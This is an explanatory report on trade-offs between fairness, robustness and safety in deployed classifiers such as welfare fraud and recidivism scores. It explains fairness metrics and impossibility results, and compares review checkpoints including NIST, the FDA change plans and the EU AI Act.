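# Fairness, robustness and safety in deployed classifiers: the trade-offs and the checkpoints for managing them

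## What fairness, robustness and safety mean for a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Welfare agencies use classifiers to pick claims for investigation, employers to shortlist applicants, banks to judge loan requests and hospitals to find patients who need attention. In most classifiers, the model gives each case a score, usually an estimate of how likely the case is to belong to a given category. The system then compares the score with a decision threshold and flags, selects or refuses everyone above it.

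The people who build, buy and regulate classifiers want them to be fair, robust and safe as well as accurate. Fairness concerns how benefits and errors fall on different groups, such as men and women or citizens and non-citizens. Robustness concerns how well the model keeps working when its inputs change, either because someone is trying to fool it or because conditions have changed. Safety concerns serious harm from the system's errors, including harm to people it should have identified but missed. The three aims overlap, and improving one sometimes worsens another. Some of these trade-offs follow from arithmetic and others do not, and telling them apart starts with counting errors.

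### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a classifier's predictions with the truth. In a system that screens benefit claims for mistakes, a "positive" case is a claim that needs investigation, so a positive prediction is bad news for the claimant. In hiring, a positive prediction would be good news for the applicant. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

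Suppose that groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants, and that 500 claims in group A and 200 in group B need investigation. The base rate, which is the share of a group's claims that need investigation, is then 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the classifier flags 80% of the claims that need investigation and 20% of those that don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
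| Faulty and not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Sound and flagged (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Sound and not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The true positive rate is the share of faulty claims that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of faulty claims that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are faulty. Precision is 80% in group A but only 50% in group B, because 800 sound claims there produce as many wrong flags as 200 faulty claims produce right ones.

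Each common measure of group fairness compares one of these rates across groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest flag rates, here 18 percentage points. The impact ratio divides a group's flag rate by the highest group's rate, here 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Researchers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), this threshold grew out of the four-fifths rule in US employment law. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the threshold has no validity outside that setting.

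*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Fairlearn measures violations as the larger of the two gaps between groups, which is zero in the example. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, and the example misses it by 30 percentage points. Calibration is a related requirement on the scores. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group should actually be positive.

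The same classifier is therefore flawless by equalized odds and poor by precision. Fairness measures also conflict in practice, as they did when the city of Amsterdam built a model to pick welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications were in order, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, so it chose to equalise another quantity, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group (18% of non-Dutch and 14% of Dutch applicants). In the worked example that share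 is 10% in group A and 16% in group B, so the group with fewer flags bears more of the needless investigations.

The choice of fairness measure depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold, calibration matters most. Demographic parity suits cases where the records are suspect, or where they are accurate but describe an injustice. However, it ignores whether the people selected were suitable. *Classification* gives the example of a firm that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The firm satisfies parity,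 and the carelessly chosen group soon has a bad track record.

On all these measures, a classifier can also score as fairer by doing worse for one group rather than better for the other. If it catches 80% of treatable patients in one group and 70% in another, the developer can close the gap by lowering the first figure to 70%. This is called levelling down, and it harms the better-treated group without benefiting anyone.

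### What the impossibility results prove

The link between base rate, precision and error rates takes three lines to derive. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. In a group of N people there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false to true positives among the flagged is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

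FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. If group B must also have 80% precision and its true positive rate stays at 80%, its false positive rate has to fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, or 5%. Precision is then equal in both groups, but a person with a sound claim is four times as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B.

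Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to settle a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, any score with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

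Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores before any threshold is applied. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who are truly positive, and the same average score in both groups for people who are truly negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

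Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, their flag rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, which in the example is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. The gap closes only if base rates match or if the classifier flags sound claims as readily as faulty ones, which would make it useless. Parity also forces errors. Even someone who knew the truth about all 2,000 claims would have to misjudge at least 300 of them to flag the same number in each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that, with unequal base rates, any classifier that satisfies parity makes large errors on at least one group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that any two of demographic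 parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

There are narrow exceptions. A classifier that never flags a sound case has 100% precision in every group, so it can also have equal error rates across groups, even if it misses people it should flag. The proofs also only cover criteria applied to the same object. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a score can stay calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions drawn from it have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews their work and adds that, if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, a designer can sometimes choose a rule that gives both equal error rates and equal precision.

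All of this takes the base rates as given, but they come from records. Arrest records count arrests rather than offences, so heavier policing of a district raises its recorded rate. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, whose labels the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. Adjusting the records does not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until base rates were equal. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies.

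### What the results leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but a classifier can still improve on several at once. Suppose the benefit agency buys a better classifier, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Precision rises to 95% in group A and 82% in group B. The precision gap shrinks from 30 points to 13, error rates stay equal across the groups, and both groups see fewer wrong flags and fewer misses. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

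Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this into an equation. They take a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and compute a weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, this sum always equals the "total unfairness budget", which is the score's mean squared error times a factor for how unevenly the groups are spread over the two outcomes. In the worked example the budget is about 0.050, and the better classifier reduces it to 0.021. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term of the sum to another, and a fix that reduces accuracy increases the total. In tests on the COMPAS data, standard fairness methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and the total with it.

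The identity is a limited guide because its terms can be positive or negative, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other in the calculation. It also leaves out demographic parity, which better prediction can worsen. With the better classifier, the flag rates are 47.5% and 22%, so the parity gap has grown from 18 points to 25.5. Greater accuracy moves flag rates towards the base rates, and an agency that considers the base rates unjust will not see that as progress.

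Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which near-equality on all three criteria requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem does not specify how near. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used tolerances that practitioners accept and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfy the identity in both groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each measure, they found many combinations as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points. Fewer combinations are possible when base rates are far from 50%, and usually also when groups combine several traits, such as race and sex, because base rates then differ more.

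They then checked whether any selection of people in five real datasets would meet the constraints. For employment in New York, with groups defined by race, such a selection existed at every list length they tried. For a Ukrainian school test in German, where outcome rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban pupils, there was none. Their search could use the true outcomes when choosing whom to select, so a model that sees only the applicants' features may never find a fair selection even where one exists.

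### Robustness: altered inputs and changed conditions

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines a robust system as one that keeps working about as well when circumstances vary. The definition comes from an international standard. Two kinds of circumstance matter for classifiers.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct answers when someone slightly alters the inputs to mislead it. For example, a claimant who learns that the model penalises a certain gap in the employment record can fill it in. To measure it, testers set a limit on the size of the alteration, search for the most damaging alteration within that limit, and count the answers that are still correct. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) also includes attacks during training, where the attacker plants false examples.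 It notes that an attack may aim to lower accuracy for one group only, so testers need a separate count for each group here too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the cases it is used on, and it can arise without anyone intending it. In Amsterdam, more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's old manual process flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a precision of 80% when half the cases are positive, but only 23% when 7% are, even though both rates stay the same. Other shifts change these rates too, for example when a form gets new questions or a new population starts to apply.

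NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. Sanderson and colleagues say that preparing a model for attacks can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the amount of training data. With few examples, it tends to raise accuracy because it keeps the model from memorising quirks of the sample. With many examples, that benefit is gone and accuracy tends to fall.

### Safety: errors weighted by harm

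Accuracy counts every error equally, so a classifier that predicts no fatal accident next year for everyone will be almost always right but protect no one. A measure of safety has to weight errors by the harm they do. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, took a definition from engineering: an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough, and safety means reducing both the expected severity of harms and the uncertainty about them. A missed tumour or a wrongful detention counts as a harm, but a badly chosen advertisement does not. The definition includes uncertainty because it is hard to predict how a model will behave on kinds of cases that are rare in its training data.

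The acceptable level of safety is a social decision. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public accepts far more deaths on the road than in commercial aviation. A usable safety requirement therefore needs a stated limit, such as "no more than 60 missed cases per 1,000 people in any group". The first classifier in the example misses 100 cases per 1,000 people in group A and 40 in group B, so it fails, even though its miss *rate* is the same in both groups.

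The weights can change which group suffers more harm. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the total is 100 × 10 + 100 = 1,100 units for group A and 40 × 10 + 160 = 560 for group B. If a false alarm does ten times the harm of a miss, group A's total is still 1,100, but group B's is 1,640. Equalized odds holds perfectly in both cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose capping the expected harm to a protected group at, for instance, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. Group A would exceed that cap with the first set of weights, and group B would exceed it with the second. People disagree widely about such weights. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

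### Where a conflict comes from

When a team reports that fairness reduces safety or robustness, the cause may be one of four things, and each needs a different response.

Some conflicts are mathematical, so no new data or algorithm will remove them. If base rates differ between groups and the classifier makes both false positives and false negatives, its error rates and precision cannot both be exactly equal across groups. Anyone can check this by putting the measured rates into the identity above. The remaining choice is which gap to accept and how large it may be.

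Scarce data can produce a conflict that looks just as firm but that better data would remove. Sanderson and colleagues describe medical developers who restrict a system to one ethnic group because they lack good data on others. This protects patients from unreliable predictions but excludes some of them from using the system. Scarce data also makes fairness harder to measure. If a test set contains 25 truly positive people from a small group and the model catches 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the low 60s to the low 90s in percentage terms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard measures often mistake noise for disparities in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. It defines a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for any test to settle whether the model treats it unfairly.

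The choice of method also affects these trade-offs. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered examples, can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when the training data are balanced. Bell and colleagues cite a method that improved both fairness and accuracy, and another, by Rodolfa and colleagues, that evened out false negative rates in four public policy problems without loss of precision. Sanderson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the literature that fairness provisions never improve accuracy and typically hinder it. Their finding that these provisions typically hinder accuracy is still compatible with Elzayn and Goldin, because constraining a given model usually reduces accuracy, while a more accurate model leaves less unfairness to distribute. Before accepting a trade-off, a team should find out whether a different method avoids it.

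The last cause is a limited budget. An agency with staff for 200 investigations will leave at least 500 of the 700 faulty claims in the example unexamined, and each place given to group A is unavailable to group B. Bell and colleagues show that with a well-calibrated score, flagging fewer people raises precision, which makes it easier to keep all the gaps small. But the people the list misses are harmed, so a short list can look fair and still be unsafe.

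Some measures don't force a choice between fairness, robustness and safety. Sanderson and colleagues report that text classifiers trained to give the same answer when someone swaps particular words, such as those that mark gender, became both fairer and harder to fool. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend leaving out features that have no causal link to the outcome, because these may stop working under new conditions and can carry unwanted bias. They also favour abstention, where the model passes uncertain cases to a person. The plainest example is reporting misses separately for each group, which checks both fairness and safety.

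### What makes a review a checkpoint

In this report, a checkpoint is a point in a system's life where specified evidence goes to someone who can require changes or stop the work. Many of the reviews that organisations regularly carry out don't meet this definition, because they could not have changed anything.

There has to be evidence that fits the decision. NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use and for documentation of the testing method, and it mentions breaking results down by segment. For the benefit classifier, this would mean a confusion matrix for each group, built from recent claims, with enough people in each group for the rates to be reliable.

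A team has to set the limit before it sees the results. In Amsterdam, for example, the model was harder on Dutch applicants by one measure and harder on everyone else by the others. A team that picks its measure afterwards can nearly always find one that its model passes, and a critic can nearly always find one that it fails. The limit also has to be attainable. A rule requiring exact equality on every measure will block all classifiers or, more likely, people will learn to ignore it. A workable rule for the example might allow at most 60 misses per 1,000 people in any group, require at least 60% precision in each, and limit the gap between their error rates to 5 percentage points. Under this rule, the first classifier fails on misses in group A and on precision in group B, while the better one passes.

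Finally, someone must have the authority to block a launch over the objections of the people who want it. Otherwise, they file the failed test result and deploy the system anyway.

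## The checkpoints that have been proposed or required

Companies, hospitals, standards bodies and lawmakers have drawn up checkpoints for classifiers. Their schemes detail the evidence a team should collect but are vaguer about who can stop the work, and few give a rule for when two aims conflict.

Two of the schemes come largely from staff at Google. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out 28 tests for deciding whether a machine-learning system is ready for use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own employees carry out before launch. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, suit any organisation that builds or uses AI. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes how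 Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina approve predictive models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules for medical devices whose models will change after approval. The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of uses.

| Scheme | Stage | Evidence demanded | Who decides | Power to stop | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | Data, model, infrastructure, live use | 28 tests, preferably automatic | The engineering team, and software for each new version | Automatic veto before a version goes live | Privacy before speed; otherwise limits the team sets |
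| Raji and colleagues | First proposal to launch | Impact assessment, data and model documentation, test results, risk analysis | Company leaders, on the auditors' advice | Leaders can delay or cancel | The company's stated principles; the acceptable gap stays open |
| NIST | Whole life of the system | Risk assessments, test results, a record of remaining risks | Whomever the organisation appoints | A decision on whether to proceed, but the framework is voluntary | Open and justified judgement |
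| ISO/IEC 42001 | Recurring, across the organisation | Risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews | Management | Management; a certifier can only withhold the certificate | The organisation's own risk criteria |
| Duke Health | Development, testing, demonstration, deployment | Documents under each governance principle | A hospital committee | Models need its approval | The committee's judgement |
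| FDA change plans | Before approval, then at each planned update | List of changes, test protocol, impact assessment | The FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each update | An update that fails its tests cannot go ahead under the plan | Limits agreed in advance |
| EU AI Act | Design to live use | Technical documentation, test results, monitoring plan | Usually the provider | Authorities can order a withdrawal | Remaining risk must be acceptable |

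### Schemes that organisations adopt by choice

The audit that Raji and colleagues propose has five stages. In the first, the product team hands over its proposal and the principles the company has committed to, and the auditors assess who could be harmed and how. In the second, the auditors interview the people who build the system and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other engineering fields that lists each foreseeable failure with its likelihood and severity. In the third, they collect the documentation for the data and the model. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write them. In the fourth, they test the system, including with inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs with the engineers.

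The paper applies these stages to two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors find that it works less well for some groups, and the company can retrain it on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to turn the feature on. The other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false positive may separate a family and a false negative may leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues accept that the company may have to delay or cancel this project.

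The framework has two weaknesses as a checkpoint. First, the auditors are employees with an interest in the product's success, and they advise leaders who may want it launched. Second, the paper raises but does not answer the question of how close to equal the results for different groups must be. It suggests borrowing the idea of a tolerable risk from safety engineering but gives no figure, so leaders can dismiss a 9-point gap in error rates as small even when the auditors report it.

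Breck and colleagues rely more on software. An automatic check passes or blocks each new version of a model before it handles real cases. They also recommend separate limits for each slice of the data, such as users in one country. A limit might require that the error rate in each slice be below 5% and have risen by less than 1% since the last version. This guards against a case they describe, in which accuracy improves by 1% overall but falls by 50% for one country.

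The 28 tests fall into four sections of seven, covering data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for carrying out a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so strong monitoring cannot make up for untested data. Within a section, however, every test counts equally. Only one of the model tests deals directly with unfairness to groups of people. A team that skips it and automates the other 27 tests still scores 6, and anything above 5 counts as exceptional. None of the seven monitoring tests concerns fairness. The last suggests comparing predictions with outcomes in slices of the data, but a team can choose slices that have nothing to do with sex or ethnicity. A classifier that becomes unfair after launch could therefore pass all seven.

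NIST's framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The decision to go ahead comes under manage. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, tells organisations to decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. They should also consider alternatives that don't use AI. They can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each serious risk, and should record the risks that remain and disclose them to the buyers and users who will bear them. These steps would make a good checkpoint if someone had the authority to say no, but the framework leaves it to the organisation to grant that authority.

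A White House plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction doesn't mention bias testing, and its effect on the framework's advice about fairness won't be clear until the revision appears.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation rather than to a particular classifier. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the effects of its systems on people, audits itself and reports the results to management. An outside certifier can confirm that it does these things. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a bank has a procedure for reviewing its loan model, but weak evidence that the model is fair.

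### Hospital committees and device regulators

Duke's scheme comes closer to the definition of a checkpoint because models need approval. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes an expert group that reviews, approves and manages predictive models meant for patient care. The group holds checkpoints as a model moves from design or purchase through testing and demonstration to deployment. The committee's two chairs are a vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the hospital system's technology arm, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. By 2022, Bedoya and colleagues were managing 52 models.

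Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists documents that a team can submit under each of the scheme's governance principles, including a staff training plan, screenshots of what a clinician will see and a fact sheet for users. The team must also document changes to the model's inputs, recommended thresholds or intended use that could bring it under different regulations. The committee may require approval from a research ethics board before anyone uses the model on patients. These documents help reviewers catch problems that a confusion matrix can't show, such as a score that nurses misread.

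The FDA normally requires manufacturers to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a model every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to seek approval for planned changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

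A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on scans from a new type of machine. The second is a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the updated model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The manufacturer cannot release an update under the plan if it misses its targets, and a change outside the plan has to go through the usual process. Of the schemes in the table, this one most clearly sets the limit before the results are known, and a regulator has agreed to that limit.

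### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many classifiers used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. Five articles matter most here:

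- Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as is feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give users the information and training they need. It also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand.
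- Article 10 covers data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm, and take steps to prevent them.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust its output too readily, override a result and stop the system.
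- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and protect the system against threats such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead it.
- Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems after sale. They must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on performance, and use the results to check that the system still complies.

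The Act doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, whereas New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent auditor. The power to stop a system usually applies only after it is on the market. A provider that learns its system doesn't comply must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and national authorities can order the same.

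The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) therefore gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act's articles leave out. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The first of these standards was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. According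 to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it applies to all sectors and is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the same presumption under the Act, so a certificate for it can't replace compliance with EN 18286.

A standard on managing bias is also planned but had not appeared by 30 July. On that date, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the quality management standard as the first to support the Act and as part of a broader suite. Providers can therefore already follow an official standard for organising their reviews, but they do not yet have the bias standard that could specify what to measure in them. The process for developing these standards has also drawn criticism, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of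 EU standards for AI* (2026) called in late November for more openness. Openness matters because a standard can settle questions that lawmakers left to judgement.

### Rules for settling a trade-off

Testing can show a team how much fairness it would give up for a given gain in robustness, but not whether the exchange is worthwhile. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes this point and explains that the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five approaches to making that choice. Together with the schemes above, these two publications yield four basic rules.

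A fixed priority puts one aim first, even when the others suffer. Breck and colleagues, for example, write that privacy should always take precedence over the speed of adding new features. NIST gives risks of death or serious injury the most urgent attention, although this sets the order of work and doesn't settle every choice between models. A fixed priority is easy to follow and takes few resources. Sanderson and colleagues object that it doesn't let teams balance their aims, and that teams may choose the winning aim because it is the easiest to achieve. Adding a second aim to break ties barely helps, because two models rarely get exactly the same result on the first.

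They also describe a milder version, in which a team sacrifices part of one aim to reduce a specific risk and then limits the damage. For example, a bank could make its login harder to fool by collecting images of customers' faces. This would reduce their privacy, so the bank would also protect the images. The approach fails if the bank has misjudged the risk or if no protection is good enough.

Minimum limits treat each aim as a condition that a model has to meet. The limits for data slices in *The ML Test Score* and the test targets in an FDA change plan both work this way. None of the five approaches in the 2024 paper uses minimum limits alone. Limits are easy to check and prevent a good result on one aim from hiding a bad one on another. But several models may pass, or none, and a model that narrowly misses one limit loses to a mediocre model that meets them all.

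Weighting turns each result into a score, multiplies it by the importance of the aim and adds up the products. It uses all the information and always produces a ranking. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the weights are subjective and that some values, such as equality, are hard to express as numbers. A weighted sum also allows high robustness to offset serious unfairness, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

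The fourth rule is a documented judgement. The version that Sanderson and colleagues take from medical ethics lets a team override one aim for the sake of another only under six conditions:

1. The team has a stronger justification for the aim it puts first.
2. Overriding the other aim has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The team overrides the other aim as little as possible.
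5. It minimises the harm that results.
6. It treats the people affected impartially.

The third condition is especially important because it requires the team to look for another method before accepting a loss. But two teams can follow all six conditions and still disagree, since one may aim for the greatest total benefit and the other for the greatest benefit to whoever is worst off. According to the paper, AI developers also lack the shared goals, established duties and professional accountability that help doctors apply such principles consistently.

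Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organisation. They propose three steps: identify likely conflicts at the start of design, set priorities or weights, and record the reasons for the decision. A team can prepare for the first step by charting the options. In their example, a bank is choosing a system that recognises customers by voice. A neural network raises accuracy by 5% over an older type of model but is harder to explain. Adding face images raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy.

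The list of aims should include more than fairness, robustness and safety. An earlier paper by Sanderson and colleagues catalogued ten interactions between aims, and several involve privacy or transparency. Developers can protect privacy by adding random noise to data or to a model, which typically lowers accuracy a little overall but can lower it much more for minorities with few records. Publishing how a classifier works helps people judge its fairness but can help some of them cheat. A checkpoint that compares only fairness with accuracy would miss both effects.

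### One choice under four rules

Suppose the benefit agency from the earlier example has to choose between three models. A missed mistake can leave a claimant with a growing debt, so the agency measures safety by the mistakes a model misses. It measures fairness by equalized odds and robustness by the share of altered claims that the model still judges correctly. All three models meet the agency's earlier limit on precision.

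| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 people, in the group with more | 30 | 58 | 65 |
| Gap in error rates | 9 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Altered claims judged correctly | 74% | 72% | 85% |

If safety has fixed priority, Model 1 wins with 30 misses. If fairness or robustness comes first, Model 3 wins.

Suppose the agency keeps its earlier limits of 60 misses per 1,000 and a 5-point gap, and also requires a model to judge at least 70% of altered claims correctly. Model 1 fails on fairness and Model 3 on safety, so only Model 2 passes, even though it is not the best on any measure. The result depends heavily on the exact limits. If the agency required 75% on altered claims, no model would pass. If it instead allowed 65 misses per 1,000, Models 2 and 3 would both pass, and the agency would need another rule to choose between them.

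To weight the three aims, the agency can score the models on each measure, giving the best 1, the worst 0 and the other a proportional score. With equal weights, Model 3 averages 0.67, Model 1 0.38 and Model 2 0.30. Model 1 overtakes Model 3 if safety gets more than 48% of the weight and the other two aims split the rest equally. Model 2 never has the highest score, whatever the weights. A blend of three parts Model 3 and one part Model 1 would beat it on all three measures, with about 56 misses, a gap of 3.75 points and 82% on altered claims, so at least one of those two models always scores higher than Model 2.

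The winner under this kind of scoring can also change just because someone adds a hopeless candidate. Suppose a fourth model has 65 misses, a 30-point gap and 20% on altered claims. The scales for fairness and robustness stretch to include these figures, which shrinks the differences between the original models' scores on those two measures. With the same equal weights, Model 1 rises to 0.86 and beats Model 3, which stays at 0.67. The agency can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees any candidates.

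The agency could justify any of the three models in a documented judgement, depending on the facts. If it has evidence that advisers coach claimants to avoid being flagged, it should give more weight to the result on altered claims, which favours Model 3. That model's 65 misses exceed the limit, so the agency has to work through the six conditions. When it searches for a better alternative, it can consider lowering the decision threshold, which would make Model 3 flag more claims and miss fewer. The agency could lower the threshold just far enough to bring the misses down to 60, then check whether investigators can handle the extra flags and whether the gap between groups stays within 5 points. If both checks succeed, it has an option that wasn't in the original table. Without evidence of coaching, the agency could use the same conditions to justify Model 2.

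Most agencies can defend a combination of these rules more easily than any one of them. The agency first applies limits to exclude models that do unacceptable harm on any aim. It then uses weights or a stated priority to choose among the models that pass, and applies the six conditions to any request for an exception. It has to set the limits, scales and weights before it sees the results.

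## Checking the objective and the data

The benefit agency could compare its three models because they all predicted the same thing from the same records. Before training anything, a team decides whether to build a classifier, what the classifier should predict, whose records it should learn from, and which data on race, health and similar traits the testers may hold. Most later tests do not check these decisions, so a mistake here can go undetected through all of them.

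### Whether to build a classifier

A prediction is useful only if it answers the question behind the decision. An agency that wants to find faulty claims can reasonably predict which claims are faulty. A hospital that offers extra nursing needs to predict who would benefit, which is harder. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and so they predict need. If extra nursing can no longer help some of the sickest patients, even perfect predictions of need will send nurses to the wrong people.

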